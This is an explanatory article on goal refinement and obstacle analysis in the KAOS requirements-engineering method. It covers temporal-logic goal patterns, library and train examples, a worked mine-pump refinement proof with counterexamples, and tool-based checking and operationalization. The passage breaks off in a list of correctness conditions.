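# Goal refinement and obstacle analysis in goal-oriented requirements engineering

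## Goals, agents and the logic in which goals are written

Goal-oriented requirements engineering is a way of deciding what a piece of software must do by first stating the purpose of the larger system around it. In goal refinement, an analyst breaks a purpose, such as moving train passengers safely, into smaller ones until a single person, device or program can be responsible for each. In obstacle analysis, a companion technique, the analyst looks for things that could happen and prevent a goal from being met. Both techniques emerged in the 1990s, largely around a method named KAOS, and both use a small vocabulary and a temporal logic, a logic for statements whose truth can change over time.

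Requirements engineering as a whole is older and broader than the goal-oriented approach. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* uses Pamela Zave's definition of the field. She defines it as the branch of software engineering concerned with the real-world goals for software systems, with their functions and constraints, and with how these relate to precise specifications of behaviour and change over time. In other words, requirements engineering means finding out what to build before building it, and keeping the answer up to date.

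The usual evidence that this work matters is old but fairly consistent. In *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, van Lamsweerde cites Barry Boehm's estimate that fixing a requirements error late can cost up to 200 times as much as fixing it during requirements engineering. He also cites Robyn Lutz, who traced safety-related software faults on NASA's Voyager and Galileo probes mainly to errors in functional and interface requirements. A 1995 survey of some 8,000 projects at 350 US companies is the most quoted evidence and probably the weakest, since it records what executives named as the cause of failure. According to van Lamsweerde's 2003 lecture slides, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, executives blamed requirements in some form in about half the responses, with missing user involvement and incomplete requirements at 13% each. "Unclear goals" came last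 among the listed causes, at 5%. The survey therefore gives little direct support to the idea that projects fail because nobody knows the goal, and the better argument for goals is that they help make requirements more complete.

### Why start from goals

A list of requirements does not by itself show whether anything is missing. Van Lamsweerde's 2001 survey, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, uses goals to define completeness, following earlier work by K. Yue. A specification is complete with respect to a set of goals if one can prove every goal from the specification together with the known properties of the domain. A requirement is pertinent if the proof of at least one goal uses it, and a requirement that no proof uses is a candidate for deletion.

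Completeness in this sense is relative to the stated goals and domain facts. The method cannot detect that a specification fails to meet a goal nobody thought of, and the proof is only as reliable as the domain facts it uses.

A goal also explains to a customer why a requirement exists. Goals tend to last longer than the requirements under them, because a requirement is one way of reaching a goal and that way may change. Van Lamsweerde reports from his industrial projects that decision makers can help choose between alternative refinements of a goal, whereas detailed requirements would be the wrong level for them.

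The KAOS method has a notation for most of this. The standard reference is "Goal-Directed Requirements Acquisition", a 1993 journal article by Anne Dardenne, Axel van Lamsweerde and Stephen Fickas. In *Goal-directed concept acquisition in requirements elicitation*, Dardenne, Fickas and van Lamsweerde (1991) had already pointed out that the analyst's model includes goals, agents and who is responsible for what, which usually disappear from the final formal specification. They proposed using the goals to drive the model's construction. KAOS first stood for "Knowledge Acquisition in autOmated Specification"; van Lamsweerde later preferred "Keep All Objectives Satisfied". In *Analysis of KAOS Meta-model*, Matulevičius and Heymans (2005) describe KAOS as a modelling language, a method and a software environment. The language and the method are the parts relevant to refinement and obstacles.

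### Wishes, facts, and who answers for them

In KAOS, a *goal* is a statement of what the whole system should bring about or preserve, where the system includes the software, the devices connected to it and the people around it. An *agent* is an active component of that system, whether a human, device or program, that has some choice in how it behaves and can therefore take responsibility for a goal. Agents are roles rather than individuals, so "train driver" is the same agent whoever is driving. Most interesting goals need several agents. Safe train transportation, for example, depends on the on-board controller, the tracking system, the driver and the passengers, and none of them can secure it alone.

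Goals have to be kept separate from facts, and KAOS takes this distinction from Michael Jackson, a British writer on software development, and Zave, his co-author on a 1993 conference paper and on "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). In *From Worlds to Machines*, a personal account of Jackson's influence, van Lamsweerde explains the distinction using grammatical moods. An indicative statement describes how the world is, such as "a car's motor speeds up when the air conditioner starts". An optative statement expresses how somebody wants the world to be, such as "the handbrake shall be released when the motor speeds up". People can negotiate, weaken or replace a wish, but they can't do the same to a fact about how the motor behaves.

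The handbrake shows what goes wrong when the two run together. Suppose a car maker wants a program to release the brake automatically. The wish, stated about the physical car, is

MotorRaising → HandbrakeReleased.

A program cannot see a motor or touch a brake. It can read one variable and set another, so the most it can guarantee is

motor.Regime = 'up' → handBrakeCtrl = 'off'.

The program's rule implies the wish about the car once two further statements are added: motor.Regime has the value 'up' exactly when the motor is speeding up, and handBrakeCtrl has the value 'off' exactly when the brake is released. So far the argument is sound. But the car maker's purpose was to release the brake when the driver wants to leave, and achieving it also requires that the motor speed up only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day, the air conditioner starts, the motor speeds up, and the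 brake is released even though nobody intends to drive off. The program meets its specification, but a statement about the world is wrong, which is why Zave, summing up the 1997 paper, calls the environment "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

Terminology in this literature varies by author. Jackson uses "requirement" for any wish about the world that the machine should help to satisfy, and "specification" for the part that the machine must satisfy alone. KAOS calls Jackson's requirement a goal. A *leaf goal* is a goal that the analyst has refined far enough to assign to one agent. It is a *requirement* if that agent is the software to be built, and an *assumption* if the agent belongs to the environment (a person, a sensor, an existing system). In his later texts, van Lamsweerde often uses "expectation" instead of "assumption".

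His slides give two examples from a library. "Loan coupon issued when book copy available" is a requirement on the library software, and "Book copy provided when loan coupon issued" is an assumption about the staff. Both are optative, since they prescribe behaviour, and the borrower needs both. The software can enforce the first by issuing the coupon, but it cannot make a librarian fetch the book. Training, procedures or supervision may do that, and a project with nothing of this kind in place has little basis for the assumption.

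A *domain property* is a fact about the world that holds whatever the software does, for instance that a train door is either open or closed. Dom denotes the set of domain properties. Van Lamsweerde also includes in Dom what he calls domain hypotheses, such as "railway tracks are in good condition". Unlike physical laws, which always hold, these hypotheses are the analyst's assumptions about the world and may be false at times.

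With these terms the completeness criterion becomes a formula. Let R be the requirements and A the assumptions. They are adequate for a goal G if

R, A, Dom ⊨ G

where the sign ⊨ stands for *entailment*: every behaviour that satisfies everything on the left also satisfies G. Van Lamsweerde calls an argument of this form a satisfaction argument. He adds the condition that the statements on the left must be consistent with each other, because a contradictory set entails anything at all, including the goal.

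### The goal graph

Few people can write down R and A in one go. In KAOS, analysts work them out in stages, using a graph whose nodes are goals. Van Lamsweerde and his colleagues took the form of this graph from problem-reduction methods used in artificial intelligence around 1970.

The graph has two kinds of link. An *AND-refinement* connects a goal to a set of subgoals that together guarantee it. An *OR-refinement* connects a goal to several alternative AND-refinements, any one of which is enough to guarantee it. In the train example in the 2003 slides, safe transportation has an AND-refinement whose subgoals include preventing collisions and keeping the doors closed while a train moves. The slides give two alternatives for preventing collisions. The current system never lets two trains onto the same block of track, while the planned system would have each train keep far enough behind the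 one in front to stop in the worst case. The goal stays the same whichever alternative a railway chooses.

People confuse OR-refinement with a split into cases, and the slides use a library example to warn against this. The goal BookRequestSatisfied has two subgoals: if a copy is available, the borrower gets it, and if no copy is available, one becomes available soon. This is an AND-refinement because the same library has to handle both cases. Logically, "(Case1 or Case2) implies X" is equivalent to "Case1 implies X, *and* Case2 implies X". The same graph also contains a genuine OR-refinement, where the alternatives are two different systems to build, a physical library or an electronic one.

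Analysts extend the graph downwards by asking HOW a goal can be achieved, which produces subgoals, and upwards by asking WHY it is needed, which produces parents. In the library example, the low-level goal "reminder issued by end of loan period if no return" exists so that copies come back on time. That matters because another borrower may be waiting, which leads to BookRequestSatisfied, and from there to the graph's broad goal of effective access to the state of the art in a field. Repeatedly asking WHY tends to uncover a parent that the source documents never mentioned, and asking HOW about that parent can turn up subgoals that everybody had missed. For this reason van Lamsweerde rejects the common view that goal-oriented methods work from the top down. In practice an analyst starts with the goals found in documents and interviews, often by searching for phrases like "in order to", and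 works in both directions.

Analysts stop asking HOW when each subgoal is small enough for one agent to achieve. They stop asking WHY at the edge of the system, where the system's agents could not achieve the next higher goal even together. For example, a library can ensure that scholars get their books, but the quality of what they then write is outside its boundary.

Some goal notations let a subgoal contribute to its parent, positively or negatively, without guaranteeing it. They include i*, which models how people and systems in an organisation depend on one another, and the NFR framework for non-functional requirements. The analyst judges whether the parent is "satisficed", meaning achieved within acceptable limits. This suits goals such as "easy to use", which have no clear test, and KAOS also uses such soft goals to choose between alternatives. A proof or a counterexample can settle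 whether a set of subgoals guarantees its parent, but no number of positive contributions amounts to such a guarantee.

### Histories and operators

An exact definition of "guarantee" in KAOS requires an exact account of behaviour. A *state* fixes the value of every variable in the system at one moment, such as which train is on which block or who has which book. A *history* is an infinite sequence of states at positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, with consecutive positions one smallest unit of time apart. The analyst chooses the unit, which can be as small as the problem requires.

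A goal is then the set of histories in which things go as desired. A system satisfies the goal if every history it could produce belongs to that set. A library that served everyone last year has therefore not satisfied its goal if it could have failed someone. G₁ entails G₂ when every history in G₁ is also in G₂. Adding a goal or domain property can only remove histories from those the model allows, so an analyst can write a model piece by piece without revisiting what earlier pieces meant.

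Formulas define these sets. The notation (H, i) ⊨ P means that P is true at position i of history H, and H ⊨ P means that P is true at position 0. The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then) have their usual meaning at a single position. The temporal operators can refer to other positions, and van Lamsweerde and Letier define them as follows.

| Notation | Reading | True at position i when |
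|---|---|---|
| ○P | next P | P is true at i + 1 |
| ●P | previously P | P is true at i − 1 |
| ◊P | eventually P | P is true at some j ≥ i |
| □P | always P | P is true at every j ≥ i |
| P U Q | P until Q | Q is true at some j ≥ i, and P is true at every k with i ≤ k < j |
| P W Q | P unless Q | P U Q is true, or □P is true |
| ◊≤d P | eventually P, within d | P is true at some j ≥ i with dist(i, j) ≤ d |
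| □≤d P | always P, up to d | P is true at every j ≥ i with dist(i, j) ≤ d |
| P ⇒ Q | P strongly implies Q | □(P → Q) is true |

"Eventually" includes the present, so ◊P is true if P is true now. "Until" (P U Q) requires Q to hold at some point, while "unless" (P W Q) allows Q never to hold, provided P holds forever. The distance dist(i, j) is the number of steps between the two positions times the length of the time unit, which lets one write deadlines in seconds or days.

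The formula P → Q applies at a single position, whereas P ⇒ Q adds "always" and means that Q is true at every position where P is true. A rule about book requests written with → would apply to the library only on its opening day.

### Four kinds of goal

Most KAOS goals fit one of four patterns, and a keyword before the goal's name indicates which. In the formulas, C is the current condition that activates the goal, T is the target condition, and N is a new condition that ends the obligation.

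| Kind | Formula | Example from a library |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | C ⇒ ◊T | A borrower who requests a book eventually has it |
| Cease | C ⇒ ◊¬T | Every loan eventually ends |
| Maintain | C ⇒ T, or C ⇒ T W N | A reserved copy stays behind the desk unless the borrower collects it |
| Avoid | C ⇒ ¬T, or C ⇒ ¬T W N | A borrower never sees another borrower's record |

(The operator W binds more tightly than ⇒, so C ⇒ T W N means C ⇒ (T W N).)

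Achieve and Cease goals require something to happen, while Maintain and Avoid goals keep behaviour within limits. Computer scientists call this the distinction between liveness and safety properties, but van Lamsweerde and Letier avoid those terms because in requirements engineering "safety goal" already means a goal about preventing injury to people.

The two Maintain formulas are easy to mix up, and a name alone will not tell them apart. Van Lamsweerde's slides ask of the goal DoorsClosedWhileMoving whether it applies only during actual movement or all the way between stations. Each reading has its own formula:

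Moving ⇒ DoorsClosed

Departed ⇒ DoorsClosed W AtNextStation

Under Moving ⇒ DoorsClosed, a train that halts in a tunnel may open its doors, because the target condition must hold only while the current condition does. The formula with W requires the doors to stay closed from departure until the next station, even if the train halts on the way.

Van Lamsweerde describes KAOS as a "two-button" approach, in which analysts use diagrams, names and careful prose definitions by default and write formulas only where the stakes justify the effort. Keywords such as Achieve and Maintain fall between the two, because an analyst who puts one in front of a goal chooses a temporal pattern without needing to know any temporal operators.

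### One request, two histories

The slides leave BookRequestSatisfied without a formula, but one version is short:

∀ p: Borrower, b: Book · Requests(p, b) ⇒ ◊Has(p, b)

A formula like this has no real-world meaning until someone states what its basic terms refer to. Jackson and Zave called such a statement a designation. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page based on their 1997 paper, explains a designation as an informal description of what an atomic formal term means. Here, Requests(p, b) is true on the day p files a request for b and on no other day. Has(p, b) is true on every day p has a copy of b on loan.

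In this example, a library has a single copy of one book, and Ann asks for it while Bill has it. Each time step is one day. Here are two ways things might go.

| Day | Ann served | Ann passed over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bill has the copy; Ann files a request | Bill has the copy; Ann files a request |
| 1 | The copy is back on the shelf | The copy is back on the shelf; Carla files a request |
| 2 | Ann has the copy | Carla has the copy |
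| 3 | Ann has the copy | The copy is back on the shelf; Bill files a request |
| 4 | Ann has the copy | Bill has the copy |
| 5 onwards | Ann keeps the copy; nobody files a request | The copy goes on passing between Carla and Bill in the same way, for ever |

The formula is true in the history where the library serves Ann. The "always" inside ⇒ requires the "if, then" statement to be true at every position, which here means every day. On day 0 there is a request, so Has(Ann, book) must be true on that day or a later one, and it is true on day 2. On every other day there is no request, so the "if" part is false, which makes the whole statement true.

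In the history where the library passes Ann over, her request of day 0 never leads to a loan. Every other request leads to a loan the next day, with Carla's request of day 1 met on day 2, Bill's of day 3 on day 4, and so on. One failure at one position makes the whole formula false, so this history violates the goal even though the library's average waiting time would look good.

A weaker formula is true in both histories:

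Requests(p, b) ⇒ ◊Available(b)

where Available(b) means that a copy is on the shelf. Ann's book does become available after her request. It becomes available over and over. An analyst who answered the HOW question with "make sure that a copy comes back" and left it there would have a subgoal that the passed-over history satisfies and a parent goal that it violates. (Catching such gaps is the business of the formal test of a refinement.) The slides get the wording right. For the case in which no copy is available, they ask for a copy within 15 days "for the requesting borrower", and the same graph contains a separate goal, CopyReserved. Those four words rule out the history in which everyone is served except Ann.

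### Why a deadline makes a goal refutable

The history in which Ann is passed over violates the goal only because it goes on forever. The first 1,000 days alone do not violate it, even though Ann has waited nearly three years by then, which is dreadful service.

The first thousand days of the record do not violate the goal, because they could be followed by days in which whoever has the copy returns it, Ann borrows it, anyone else still waiting gets it in turn, and nobody files another request after that. The combined history satisfies the goal at every position. The same argument works for a record of any finite length, so no finite history refutes an Achieve goal that has no deadline. Anyone testing or auditing the library only has finite records, so no test could show that the goal has been violated.

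The argument assumes that the rescuing continuation is possible. Suppose the only copy burns on day 7, and Dom contains the facts that burnt books stay burnt and that this library never buys replacements. Then the seven days of history and Dom together refute the goal, although no finite record can refute the formula by itself.

The goal is no easier to confirm. In the served history, Ann's request is met by day 2, but the goal covers every request that anybody will ever make, and the library may ignore a later one. Maintain and Avoid goals can't be confirmed this way either, but they can be refuted. A single moment at which a moving train has an open door refutes Moving ⇒ DoorsClosed, whatever happens afterwards.

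Adding a deadline gives an Achieve goal the same property. Borrow the 15 days from the slides' subgoal and apply them to the whole request:

Requests(p, b) ⇒ ◊≤15d Has(p, b)

With one day as the time unit, the right-hand side is shorthand for a finite list of alternatives: Ann has the book on the day of the request, or on the day after, and so on up to the fifteenth day after it. In the served history she has it after two days, so the formula is true. In the passed-over history she does not have it on any day from 0 to 15, and those sixteen daily records are enough to show that the library failed. Getting the book on day 16 would not change this, because the formula does not cover that day.

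Adding a deadline strengthens the goal. The version with a deadline entails the version without one, but not the reverse. A library that serves every borrower on the twentieth day satisfies the original goal but violates the 15-day version every time. Choosing 15 days over 20 is therefore a decision about what the library owes people, and it should be made by those who run and use the library, not by whoever writes the formulas.

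The lack of a deadline also causes trouble further down the graph, when a goal is assigned to an agent. Van Lamsweerde lists five reasons why an agent may be unable to take on a goal as it stands, and one is that the goal sets a target in an unbounded future. In the library example, the agent acts one step at a time, and making Ann wait until tomorrow is always permitted, because the goal can still be met later. The agent can therefore make her wait forever, which violates the goal, without ever taking a forbidden step. With a 15-day limit, there comes a day when the agent may no longer make her wait and must act.

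An open-ended "eventually" works reasonably well near the top of a goal graph, where it records a purpose that several agents will share, but a leaf goal needs a deadline. Van Lamsweerde's notation changed in the same direction. His paper with Letier writes the Achieve pattern as C ⇒ ◊T, while the later *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* includes the deadline in the pattern, as ◊≤T. The plain ◊ is the more useful default for defining the category, because any deadline then remains visible as a separate choice.

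## When subgoals guarantee a parent goal, shown on a mine pump

Water seeps into a coal mine and collects in a sump, a pit at the bottom of the shaft, and a pump lifts it to the surface. The mine floods if the pump is off for too long, but running the pump while the air contains too much methane can cause an explosion. This control problem is a standard example in specification research, and it is small enough to allow a full proof that a set of subgoals guarantees its parent goal.

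*CONIC* (Kramer, Magee and colleagues, 1983) uses a mine pump to illustrate a way of building control software that runs on several computers at once. In this version, a detector at a high-water mark starts the pump, which runs until a second detector reports low water. A nearby monitoring station measures methane, carbon monoxide and airflow, and the pump must not run when methane exceeds a set limit. Mahony and Hayes's *A case-study in timed refinement* (1992) specifies a simple pump controller and proves the first refinement of that specification correct. The formulas below come from Letier and van Lamsweerde's *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals* (2002), which treats the pump in KAOS.

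The survival of the miners is at the top of the goal graph. The top and one branch look like this:

- The miners survive
  - Avoid[MineOverflowed]
    - Maintain[PumpOnWhenHighWater]
      - HighWaterDetected
      - PumpSwitchOnWhenHighWaterDetected
      - PumpOnWhenPumpSwitchOn
  - The pump never sets off the methane
  - An alarm gets the miners out in time when water or methane becomes critical

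The rest of this section concerns PumpOnWhenHighWater and the three subgoals under it.

### Three conditions on an AND-refinement

Every formal refinement in KAOS leaves the analyst with something to prove, an idea for which Letier and van Lamsweerde cite Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996), *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*. Van Lamsweerde states it as three conditions on a parent goal G and its subgoals G₁ to Gₙ:

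1. Entailment: G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊨ G
2. Consistency: G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊭ false
3. Minimality: for each subgoal Gᵢ, the other subgoals and Dom ⊭ G

The sign ⊭ means "does not entail", and "false" stands for a statement that no history satisfies. The consistency condition therefore requires at least one history in which Dom and all the subgoals are true together. Van Lamsweerde calls the entailment condition "completeness", because a refinement that fails it is missing a subgoal. In the library example, refining "Ann gets the book" into only "the book becomes available again" fails this condition.

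Minimality matters less than the other two. A refinement with an unnecessary subgoal still guarantees its parent, but someone will have to build or enforce something the parent does not need.

### The proof

Letier and van Lamsweerde write the parent goal for any mine m and pump p:

m.WaterLevel ≥ 'High' ∧ HasPump(m, p) ⇒ ○ p.Motor = 'On'

For a single mine with a single pump, this shortens to

HighWater ⇒ ○MotorOn

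so one time step after any moment of high water, the motor is on. The subgoals follow the signal from the water to the motor:

| Subgoal | Formula | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|
| HighWaterDetected | HighWater ⇒ FlagOn | the water sensor |
| PumpSwitchOnWhenHighWaterDetected | FlagOn ⇒ ○SwitchOn | the control software |
| PumpOnWhenPumpSwitchOn | SwitchOn ⇒ MotorOn | the pump |

The controller's formula comes from Letier and van Lamsweerde. The other two are the simplest formulas that fit the subgoals' names and the parent goal's timing. The controller's subgoal is a requirement, while the other two are assumptions about equipment.

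The proof takes any history that satisfies all three subgoals and any position i in it at which the water is high.

1. HighWaterDetected applies at every position, so the flag is on at i.
2. Because the flag is on at i, PumpSwitchOnWhenHighWaterDetected puts the switch on at i + 1.
3. PumpOnWhenPumpSwitchOn also applies at i + 1, so the motor is on at i + 1.
4. The motor is therefore on one step after i. Since i could be any position with high water, HighWater ⇒ ○MotorOn is true in the whole history.

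If the last subgoal used → instead of ⇒, the third step would fail, because the motor would have to follow the switch only at position 0.

With several mines, the proof also requires Dom to contain the fact that each controller's flag belongs to the same mine as the pump on its switch. The controller's formula refers to the controller's flag and switch, but not to a mine or a pump. Without this fact, high water in one mine could start the pump in another even when every subgoal is satisfied.

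### Dropping a subgoal

A subgoal is necessary if at least one history satisfies the other two subgoals but violates the parent goal. In each history below, the same state repeats forever.

| Subgoal dropped | Water | Flag | Switch | Motor | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighWaterDetected | high | off | off | off | The sensor is dead |
| PumpSwitchOnWhenHighWaterDetected | high | on | off | off | The software ignores the flag |
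| PumpOnWhenPumpSwitchOn | high | on | on | off | The motor has burnt out |

With a dead sensor, for example, the flag is never on, so the controller is not required to do anything. The switch is never on either, so the motor is not required to run. Both remaining subgoals are true while the mine fills with water, so the refinement is minimal.

Minimality limits only the number of subgoals, so each can still be far stronger than necessary. For example, the subgoals "the switch is always on" and "the motor is on whenever the switch is on" together entail the parent goal, are consistent, and are both needed. But they also keep the pump running constantly, even when the sump is dry. In *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, Letier and van Lamsweerde use a controller that never turns the switch off to explain why they add a condition for assigning a goal to an agent.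 The agent must be able to satisfy the goal without restricting its behaviour more than the goal does.

For an OR-refinement, each alternative has to meet the three conditions on its own. Suppose the mine could instead post a miner at the sump who throws the switch by hand. That alternative has two subgoals:

HighWater ⇒ ○SwitchOn

SwitchOn ⇒ MotorOn

In the manual alternative, if the water is high at i, the switch and the motor are both on at i + 1, so the subgoals guarantee the parent goal. If the analyst had left the motor subgoal out of this alternative, including it in the automatic one would not help, because a mine that chooses the manual alternative has no reason to enforce the subgoals of the automatic one.

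### One step of sensor delay

HighWaterDetected requires the flag to go on in the very state in which the water reaches the mark. In *Agent-Based Tactics*, Letier and van Lamsweerde rule out this kind of instant reaction for agents in general. Their example is a train controller, which cannot detect that the train is moving and close the doors within the same state. Taken strictly, the rule covers sensors too, although the same paper accepts an instant formula for a sensor on an aircraft's wheels. It also allows for sensor goals with delays and tolerances, and a slower sensor is easy to write down:

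HighWater ⇒ ○FlagOn

With this subgoal in place of the original, the proof breaks. The flag now goes on at i + 1 and the switch and motor at i + 2, but the parent requires the motor at i + 1. Here is a history that satisfies the three subgoals and violates the parent:

| Step | Water | Flag | Switch | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | normal | off | off | off |
| 1 | high | off | off | off |
| 2 | high | on | off | off |
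| 3 onwards | high | on | on | on |

The water is high at step 1 and the motor is still off at step 2. No component is faulty.

One could repair the refinement by giving the parent a deadline of two steps:

HighWater ⇒ ◊≤2 MotorOn

The proof now goes through, since the motor is on at i + 2. But the new parent is weaker than it looks. If the water stays high, a pump that runs for one step in every three satisfies it, because the next running step is never more than two steps away. The original goal did not allow that. A better repair is

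HighWater ⇒ ○○MotorOn

which moves the reaction from one step to two and still keeps the motor running for as long as the water stays high. The three subgoals guarantee this version as well.

Either repair weakens PumpOnWhenHighWater, so the analyst has to check that the parent goal still holds and the mine doesn't overflow. Suppose the water starts below the high mark, rises by at most 1 cm per step while the motor is off, and falls whenever the motor is on. At the first step of high water, the level is less than 1 cm above the mark. It can rise for one more step before the motor starts under the original goal, and for two under the repaired goal. The high mark now needs to be 3 cm below the point of overflow, where 2 cm used to be enough. If the sump has no room for that, the analyst can instead lower the detector or buy a faster one.

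### Contradictory subgoals entail everything

In the mine pump papers, the methane alarm has a goal of its own: when the measured methane is critical, the alarm goes on within d time units. Suppose somebody refines it into these two subgoals:

□MotorOn

□¬MotorOn

Neither subgoal mentions methane or an alarm, but together they entail the alarm goal. Entailment fails only if some history satisfies the premises and violates the conclusion, and no history satisfies both of these subgoals. Logicians call this vacuous entailment. The pair also passes the minimality test, since neither subgoal alone entails anything about the alarm, so consistency is the only one of the three conditions that it fails.

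Nobody would write that pair down, but a contradiction that depends on Dom is easier to miss. An engineer worried about motors that fail to restart might ask that the pump never stop. A colleague worried about burning out the pump might ask that it never run when the water is below the low mark. The two subgoals are compatible in a mine so wet that the level never drops that far. But if Dom includes the fact that a pump that never stops will eventually bring the water below the low mark, no history satisfies both subgoals and that fact.

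Even a consistent set of subgoals can be useless. If we add a fourth subgoal to the original three, requiring the switch to be always off, then the flag can never be on, because it would turn on the switch, and the water can never be high, because that would turn on the flag. The set is consistent, since a history without high water satisfies it, and it entails the parent goal, but only by ruling out the high water that the pump is meant to handle. A simple safeguard is to add ◊HighWater to the set and test consistency again.

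The size of the goal graph makes this harder. Van Lamsweerde explains in *Requirements Engineering* that once the three subgoals entail PumpOnWhenHighWater, they can replace it in the argument that the mine never overflows, and the same substitution works at each level up to the top goal. An analyst can therefore check entailment one refinement at a time. But the analyst must test the leaf goals of the whole graph together for consistency, because two branches can each be consistent and still contradict each other.

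### The right parent and a true Dom

A refinement can meet all three conditions even when nobody should want the parent goal. PumpOnWhenHighWater has no exception for methane, so it requires the motor to run whenever the water is high, even in an explosive atmosphere. This breaks the safety rule in the original coal board example, but the proof above is still valid. The conflict appears once the analyst also writes down the methane goal and the pump's operations. Only people who know the mine can judge whether the parent goal is right, because the three conditions cover only its relation to its subgoals.

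They also have to judge whether Dom is true. The argument about the 3 cm margin assumes that a running pump always lowers the water, which is false when water enters faster than the pump can remove it. The mine then floods even though the proof is still valid.

The assumptions about equipment carry the same risk, but a designer can at least arrange for failures to be reported. *Mine Pump (Failure Detection Subsytem)*, from the LaFHIS research group in Buenos Aires, models a design in which a watchdog program regularly sends a request to the water sensor. If the watchdog finds no acknowledgement from the previous cycle, it records a fault, which another program forwards to a remote console. The property to verify is that the operator always learns of a dead sensor before a deadline. If it holds, the assumption HighWaterDetected can still be false, but only for a limited time without the operator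 knowing.

### Checking refinements by machine

The pump proof fits on half a page, but a real goal graph can contain hundreds of refinements, and proving them by hand is tedious and error-prone. Three kinds of tool can do part of the work.

A *theorem prover* builds a proof from logical rules. Van Lamsweerde's example is STeP, the Stanford Temporal Prover. A finished proof covers histories of every length and any number of mines. He notes that a prover needs an expert to guide it, and that a failed attempt gives no real clue to why it failed. The subgoals may be too weak, or the expert may have missed a step. Analysts can save some of this effort by reusing refinements that somebody has already proved in general form.

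A *model checker* explores every state that a finite model can reach. Letier and van Lamsweerde planned to connect their tools to one named NuSMV. The pump is easy to check because its four yes-or-no variables (water, flag, switch, motor) allow only sixteen states. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles that number, so larger models can become too big to explore. If the checker finishes, its answer is conclusive for the model, and if it finds a failure, it produces a history that shows it. It cannot find errors that the analyst removed while making the model finite. For example, a real water level varies continuously, and an analyst who reduces it to "normal" and "high" cannot represent a sump that goes from normal to overflowing within one time step.

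A *bounded satisfiability solver* looks directly for a counterexample, that is, a history that satisfies

G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ∧ Dom ∧ ¬G

Van Lamsweerde describes how the tool FAUST does this. The user chooses specific objects, such as one mine and one pump, and a maximum length for the history. FAUST translates the formula for the solver, runs the solver, and translates any history the solver finds back into the terms of the goal model. Given the slow sensor and the original parent goal, a solver could return the four-row table above, and the user could work out the repair from the gap between the water rising and the motor starting.

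The same solver can test all three conditions on the pump with five searches. One search is for a counterexample to entailment and should fail. Another leaves out ¬G and should succeed, which shows consistency. The other three leave out one subgoal each and should also succeed, which shows minimality. A success is conclusive because the solver produces a history that can be inspected. A failure only means that no such history exists within the chosen limits, so, as van Lamsweerde says, a bounded search can show that a goal model has bugs but not that it has none. This limitation affects entailment, the most important condition, because it is the only one that depends on a failed search.

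Both limits can hide real errors. Suppose the motor cuts out to cool after running continuously for 100 steps, and the analyst has weakened the motor subgoal to allow for this. The parent now fails, but only in histories longer than 100 steps, so a solver with a limit of 50 steps finds nothing. Similarly, if Dom lacks the fact that each flag and switch belong to the same mine, a search with one mine will never reveal the omission, because the error can occur only if there is a second mine whose pump can start in place of the first.

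## From goals to operations and conflicts in the mine pump

The controller's leaf goal, FlagOn ⇒ ○SwitchOn, defines which histories are acceptable. A programmer also needs to know what the controller can do in a single step, and when it may or must do it. Operationalization provides this information. The analyst describes the controller's *operations*, each a change of state lasting one time step, and derives conditions on them that guarantee the goal. The analyst describes a longer activity with two operations, one to start it and one to end it.

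### Permissions and obligations

Letier and van Lamsweerde give the controller two operations, SwitchPumpOn and SwitchPumpOff. Each has a domain precondition (DomPre) and a domain postcondition (DomPost), which define what the operation does but not when the controller should perform it. For SwitchPumpOn, DomPre is that the switch is off and DomPost is that it is on. For SwitchPumpOff, the two conditions are reversed.

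The analyst then adds required conditions, which prescribe when the operation should take place. In the formulas below, *op* is shorthand for DomPre ∧ ○DomPost and means that the operation takes place at the current position.

| Required condition R | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Required precondition (ReqPre) | op ⇒ R | Permission: the operation may take place only when R is true |
| Trigger condition (ReqTrig) | R ∧ DomPre ⇒ op | Obligation: the operation must take place when R and DomPre are true |
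| Required postcondition (ReqPost) | op ⇒ ○R | R must be true after the operation |

Each required condition is labeled with the goal it serves. Van Lamsweerde illustrates this with OpenDoors, an operation on a train. One required precondition is that the measured speed is zero, which serves the goal of keeping the doors closed while the train moves. Another is that the train is at a platform, so that passengers can get on and off safely. The trigger is that the train has just stopped, which serves the goal of not delaying passengers. If the railway gave up that goal, the analyst would know to delete the trigger.

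### Why the trigger alone is not enough

For the pump, the obvious first step is to make FlagOn a trigger condition on SwitchPumpOn. If the flag is on and the switch is off, the controller must turn the switch on. This looks like the goal in different words, but it permits the following history:

| Step | Flag | Switch | What the trigger requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off | Turn the switch on |
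| 1 | on | on | Nothing, because the switch is already on |
| 2 | on | off | Turn the switch on |
| 3 | on | on | Nothing, because the switch is already on |

If this pattern continues, the pump runs only half the time while the water stays high. The controller meets every obligation, but the goal fails at step 1, where the flag is on and the switch goes off one step later.

Letier and van Lamsweerde supply the missing condition by adding the required precondition ¬FlagOn to the other operation, SwitchPumpOff, so the controller may turn the pump off only when the flag is not on. The proof that the two conditions together guarantee the goal starts from an arbitrary position i at which the flag is on.

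1. If the switch is off at i, the trigger on SwitchPumpOn applies, so the switch is on at i + 1.
2. If the switch is on at i, suppose it were off at i + 1. That change would be an application of SwitchPumpOff, which requires the flag not to be on at i. But the flag is on at i, so the switch must still be on at i + 1.

In both cases the switch is on at i + 1, which is what the goal requires.

### What counts as a correct operationalization

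Let [R] be the formula that the table above gives for a required condition R. According to Letier and van Lamsweerde, conditions R₁ to Rₙ correctly operationalize a goal G if they satisfy three requirements:

1. Completeness: [R₁], …, [Rₙ] ⊨ G
2. Consistency: [R₁], …, [Rₙ] ⊭ false
3. Minimality: G ⊨ [R₁], …, [Rₙ]

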